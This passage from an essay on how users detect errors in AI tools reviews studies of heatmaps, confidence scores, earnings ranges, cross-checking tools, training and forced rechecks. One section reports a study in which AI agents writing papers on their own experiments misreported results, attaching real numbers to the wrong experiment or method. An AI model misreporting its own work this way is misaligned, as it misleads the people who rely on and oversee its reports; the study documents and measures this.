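The effect was modest, and the errors all went in one direction. The "true" suitability of each applicant was only the average opinion of six psychology graduate students, so some participants may have had good reasons to depart from an estimate counted as accurate. Only about 40% of participants had selected applicants before, but accounting for this did not change the main results.

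Surprise is less help to lay users, because people can be surprised only if they expect something. A recruiter who has read hundreds of CVs will find it odd if a strong applicant scores 20%, but a newcomer who doesn't know what score to expect will probably find 20% as plausible as 60%. Even for people who know the work, surprise doesn't always indicate an error, because a tool that is better than its user will sometimes surprise them by being right.

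### Heatmaps in a factory and a clinic

Explanations worked better in the two experiments reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In 2021, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each inspected 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect. An AI system gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the system could be wrong. Half of the workers also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking where the system suspected a defect. In 2024, 113 American radiologists did a similar task with 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lesion.

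With heatmaps, the factory workers' balanced accuracy rose from 88.6% to 96.3% and the radiologists' from 79.1% to 83.8%. This measure averages the success rates on good and defective boards so that the many good ones don't dominate. With or without heatmaps, the workers spent about five seconds on each board and the radiologists about ten on each X-ray.

But people can make better decisions without spotting the AI's errors. The published rates imply that the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. The table shows roughly how many mistakes each person made on average.

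| Mistake | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory worker overruled the AI when it was right (195 boards) | 12.7 | 2.7 |
| Factory worker accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong (5 boards) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Radiologist overruled the AI when it was right (45 X-rays) | 12.4 | 8.1 |
| Radiologist accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong (5 X-rays) | 2.1 | 2.5 |

The heatmaps helped people mainly by stopping them from overruling correct answers. The factory workers also became better at catching the AI's errors, overruling 96.9% of its wrong predictions with heatmaps and 86.4% without them. The radiologists overruled fewer with heatmaps, 50.8% compared with 57.7%, though with so few errors per person this could be chance. Only the factory workers' results fully support Senoner and colleagues' conclusion that experts with explanations were more likely to follow the AI when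 it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

An explanation seems to help people spot errors when it points to something they can quickly check and judge for themselves. If the heatmap marked a spot on a circuit board, the worker could compare it with a photograph of a faultless board on the same screen and see whether a part was missing. A radiologist could also look at the marked spot but might still not know whether a faint shadow was a lesion. In the hiring experiment, participants had to compare five bars with a CV and decide how much a good grade should count, with no reference to go by.

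Expertise explains the difference less well. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with online workers who had no experience of it, and heatmaps improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, almost as much as the 7.7 points for factory workers. But the experiments differ in many other ways, so comparing them can only suggest which factors matter.

For an office tool, this would favour explanations that lead back to the original document. If the invoice tool draws a box around the place where it read "12,000", the clerk can see at a glance that the invoice has a decimal point after the 12. A chart showing that "supplier history" counted for the payment and "amount" against it doesn't show the clerk where on the invoice to look. Even a good heatmap can't direct anyone to a defect that the system has missed completely.

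### Confidence scores

In Senoner and colleagues' experiments, participants who saw no heatmap were shown a number much like a confidence score, but the factory workers among them still overruled about 13 correct predictions each. They didn't know how accurate the system was. The scale may also have confused them, since 85 out of 100 looks like a good mark but meant that the system had flagged a possible fault.

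A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right, so that about 90% of the answers with a score of 90% are correct. A calibrated score can still be useless for finding errors. For example, if a tool that is right 90% of the time gave every answer a score of 90%, the score would be calibrated but would not help a user decide which answers to check.

A confidence score that is too high can still be useful if it separates good answers from bad ones. Suppose a tool reports 99% confidence in answers that are right 95% of the time, and 90% in answers that are right 60% of the time. A clerk who believed these figures would trust the tool far too much, but one who knew that answers marked 90% were often wrong could check those first. To learn this, somebody has to compare the scores with the correct answers.

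### Ranges and hedged wording

A tool can also express uncertainty as a range. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this with 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash in four American cities. A website recommended which hours to work and estimated what the driver would earn. Drivers used it on seven days within two weeks and answered questions about it each day.

One version gave a single estimate for the week and another gave one for each day. A third added a range that left out the lowest and highest tenth of past results. The fourth had the same range but more cautious wording. It referred to what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average, while the third gave an estimate of what "you will earn".

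Before trying the schedule, drivers who saw a range rated their trust at 4.18 out of five, compared with 3.34 for those who saw a single weekly figure. The researchers had expected ranges to lower trust by making errors more visible. Drivers who saw the range with the cautious wording rated their trust at 3.37. But in the researchers' model, they were about 27 percentage points more likely than those who saw the single figure to plan to keep using the tool from one day to the next. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cautious wording may have given drivers more realistic expectations, so they had less reason to give up.

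This result is encouraging, but the study measured trust and continued use, not whether drivers recognised a bad estimate. Each version had only about a dozen users, and 18 of the 51 drivers dropped out before the end, more from some versions than others.

The interviews show how people can misread a range. Three of the drivers who had seen a range said they focused to some extent on the optimistic figure. One of them also lost trust in the tool, partly because the pessimistic figure seemed too low, although it was based on drivers' actual earnings. Even a perfectly accurate range of this kind should miss about one result in five. Over seven independent results, the chance that at least one falls outside it is 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 79%. A driver who doesn't know this may take a normal bad day as proof that the tool is wrong.

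### When two tools agree

Users who don't want to rely on one tool's confidence can ask a second tool. Thinh and colleagues watched 22 people do this with a browser extension for checking claims in articles. Participants read an article about the film industry and had the underlying data on 1,724 films. They could ask for an automatic verdict, question a chatbot, look through the table or draw their own charts. The researchers had planted six claims in the article. Three were true, two were misleading and one could not be settled from the data.

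Agreement between tools made participants more confident, and inconsistent answers made them less confident. One participant was "mostly sure" of an answer if both AI tools gave it, and considered it "100% correct" if a chart also confirmed it. Another stopped using the automatic verdicts after one of them was wrong. But both AI tools ran on the same model, GPT-4.1, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

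Participants rated their confidence in their verdicts at 6.35 out of 7 on average. On the planted claims, they were right in 42 of 45 cases where the claim was true, but in only 15 of 29 where it was misleading. The automatic verdicts were right in 12 of those 29. Most of the mistakes concerned one claim, which started from the fact that dramas had the highest average rating and concluded that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. The average was correct, and a participant who charted it would have seen dramas at the top, but the chart would not have supported the conclusion.

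These participants were recruited through universities and research groups, were comfortable with charts and knew that their task was to find errors. An office worker reading a report for another reason would probably catch fewer errors. Checking was also slow. Sessions averaged 24 minutes for six verdicts, or about four minutes per verdict, including the time to read the article.

### The right number in the wrong place

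A source link allows a simpler check, since the user can open the document and look for the number. Many people skip even that, including about half of the employees surveyed at the company with the HR tool. Those who do look can still be misled, because the number may appear in the source but mean something else there.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, measured how often this happens in research papers that AI agents wrote about their own experiments. The researchers checked 211 reported results against the agents' files. They found 158 in the right place, 47 that belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six that were not in the files at all. One paper reported the older method's score as the new method's. Another reported 1.57 as a multiplier, but that number appeared in the files only as a time in seconds.

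The sample shows what kind of mistake to expect, but not how often agents get numbers wrong, because the researchers deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers were real numbers in the wrong place. Checking numbers only by searching for them would have missed 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones.

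A chatbot might report that March sales were £48,000. The user searches the spreadsheet, finds 48,000 and is satisfied, but that figure is in the forecast column. To catch the mistake, the user has to read the row and column headings too. In a large file, finding the number is even weaker evidence that the chatbot is right. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly altered reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files.

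The researchers built a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the words around it in the files. It then substitutes slightly different numbers and approves the original only if it fits better than all of them. Of the 85 numbers it approved, 78 were correct. But it approved few numbers overall, and in a fresh sample, 19 of the 31 it did not approve were also correct, so a user who took "not verified" to mean "false" would have been wrong about most of them.

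Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model given the same evidence, recognised nearly all the correct numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven of them. In the part of the sample kept for comparing the two methods, 51 of the 52 numbers that both approved were correct. Agreement was strong evidence here because the two methods tend to make different mistakes.

### What laypeople ask about

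People who know little about AI don't necessarily ask for pointers or warnings. In *Information that matters* (2025), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues had such people decide whether to adopt each of two systems, one that predicts people's job prospects and one that monitors older people's health through a wristband. Participants could question the researchers, who answered aloud.

The questions covered the system's data, context, use and technical specifications. Participants who saw high risks wanted to know the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it worked. Both are sensible questions before adopting a system, but an employee who has to use it anyway also needs to know which of its answers might be wrong. A good account of the system's purpose and data won't identify those answers.

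Participants became more confident after hearing the answers, but their understanding didn't always improve as much. They had trouble finding the information they needed and judging how well they had understood it, and some tried to have somebody else understand it for them. Similarly, the bar charts in the hiring experiment made people feel they understood more but didn't help them find the errors. A firm that asks staff whether an explanation was clear may therefore get a misleading answer. It would learn more by giving them some outputs it knows to be wrong and counting how many they catch.

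### Training

Trainers can also use wrong outputs as examples. Laypeople seem to be influenced more by a few experiences of their own than by test results, so a clerk who has seen the tool misread three handwritten receipts may remember the problem better than one who has read that it gets 8% of them wrong. But seeing errors can also make people trust a tool too little, as with the participant who gave up on the automatic verdicts after one error. A trainer could reduce this risk by also showing a realistic number of receipts that the tool read correctly.

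Training takes time only once, rather than on every answer as checking does. But training can only help people use information they have. A clerk who knows that the tool struggles with handwriting still needs the receipt to check its reading, and a manager who reads no Polish won't learn to judge a Polish contract from an afternoon's training. Training also goes out of date if the supplier changes the model.

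### Forced second looks

Hunsicker and colleagues recommend putting less emphasis on explanations and more on getting people to think about the output and the task. A firm can force this by making users look again before they confirm a decision. Whether it pays depends on how much the second look costs and how many errors it catches. If a look costs *c*, catches a share *r* of the errors, and each error it catches saves *L*, then it pays when the tool's error rate is above

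*c* / (*r* × *L*).

In the earlier expense claims example, a check cost £1, caught every error and saved £50 per error, so checking was worth the cost when the error rate was above 2%. If tired clerks catch only half of the errors, the rate must be above 4%. If the tool marks the relevant line on the receipt and this cuts the cost of a check to 10p, checking is worth it above 0.4%, even when clerks catch only half of the errors. Reducing the cost of a check can therefore do more to make checking worthwhile than ordering people to be careful.

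A firm can also save time by asking for a second look only when a worker and the AI disagree. The factory workers who saw only a score disagreed with the AI on roughly 17 of the 200 boards, and those boards contained almost all of their mistakes. Rechecking all 200 boards at five seconds each would take about 17 minutes, while rechecking only the disagreements would take less than a minute and a half. Nobody tested whether a second look would have corrected the mistakes, and this approach would miss errors that the worker and the AI shared.

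This works only if users have formed their own opinion. Someone who accepts whatever is on the screen never disagrees with it, so the prompt never appears. The firm could make users record their own answer before they see the tool's, which would also stop a wrong number from influencing that answer. In the hiring experiment, people rated applicants lower when the algorithm's number was lower, even though they had the CV. But recording an answer first means doing the whole task by hand, so the firm would probably require it only for a random sample of cases. It would still be of little use to a newcomer who can't do the task without the tool.
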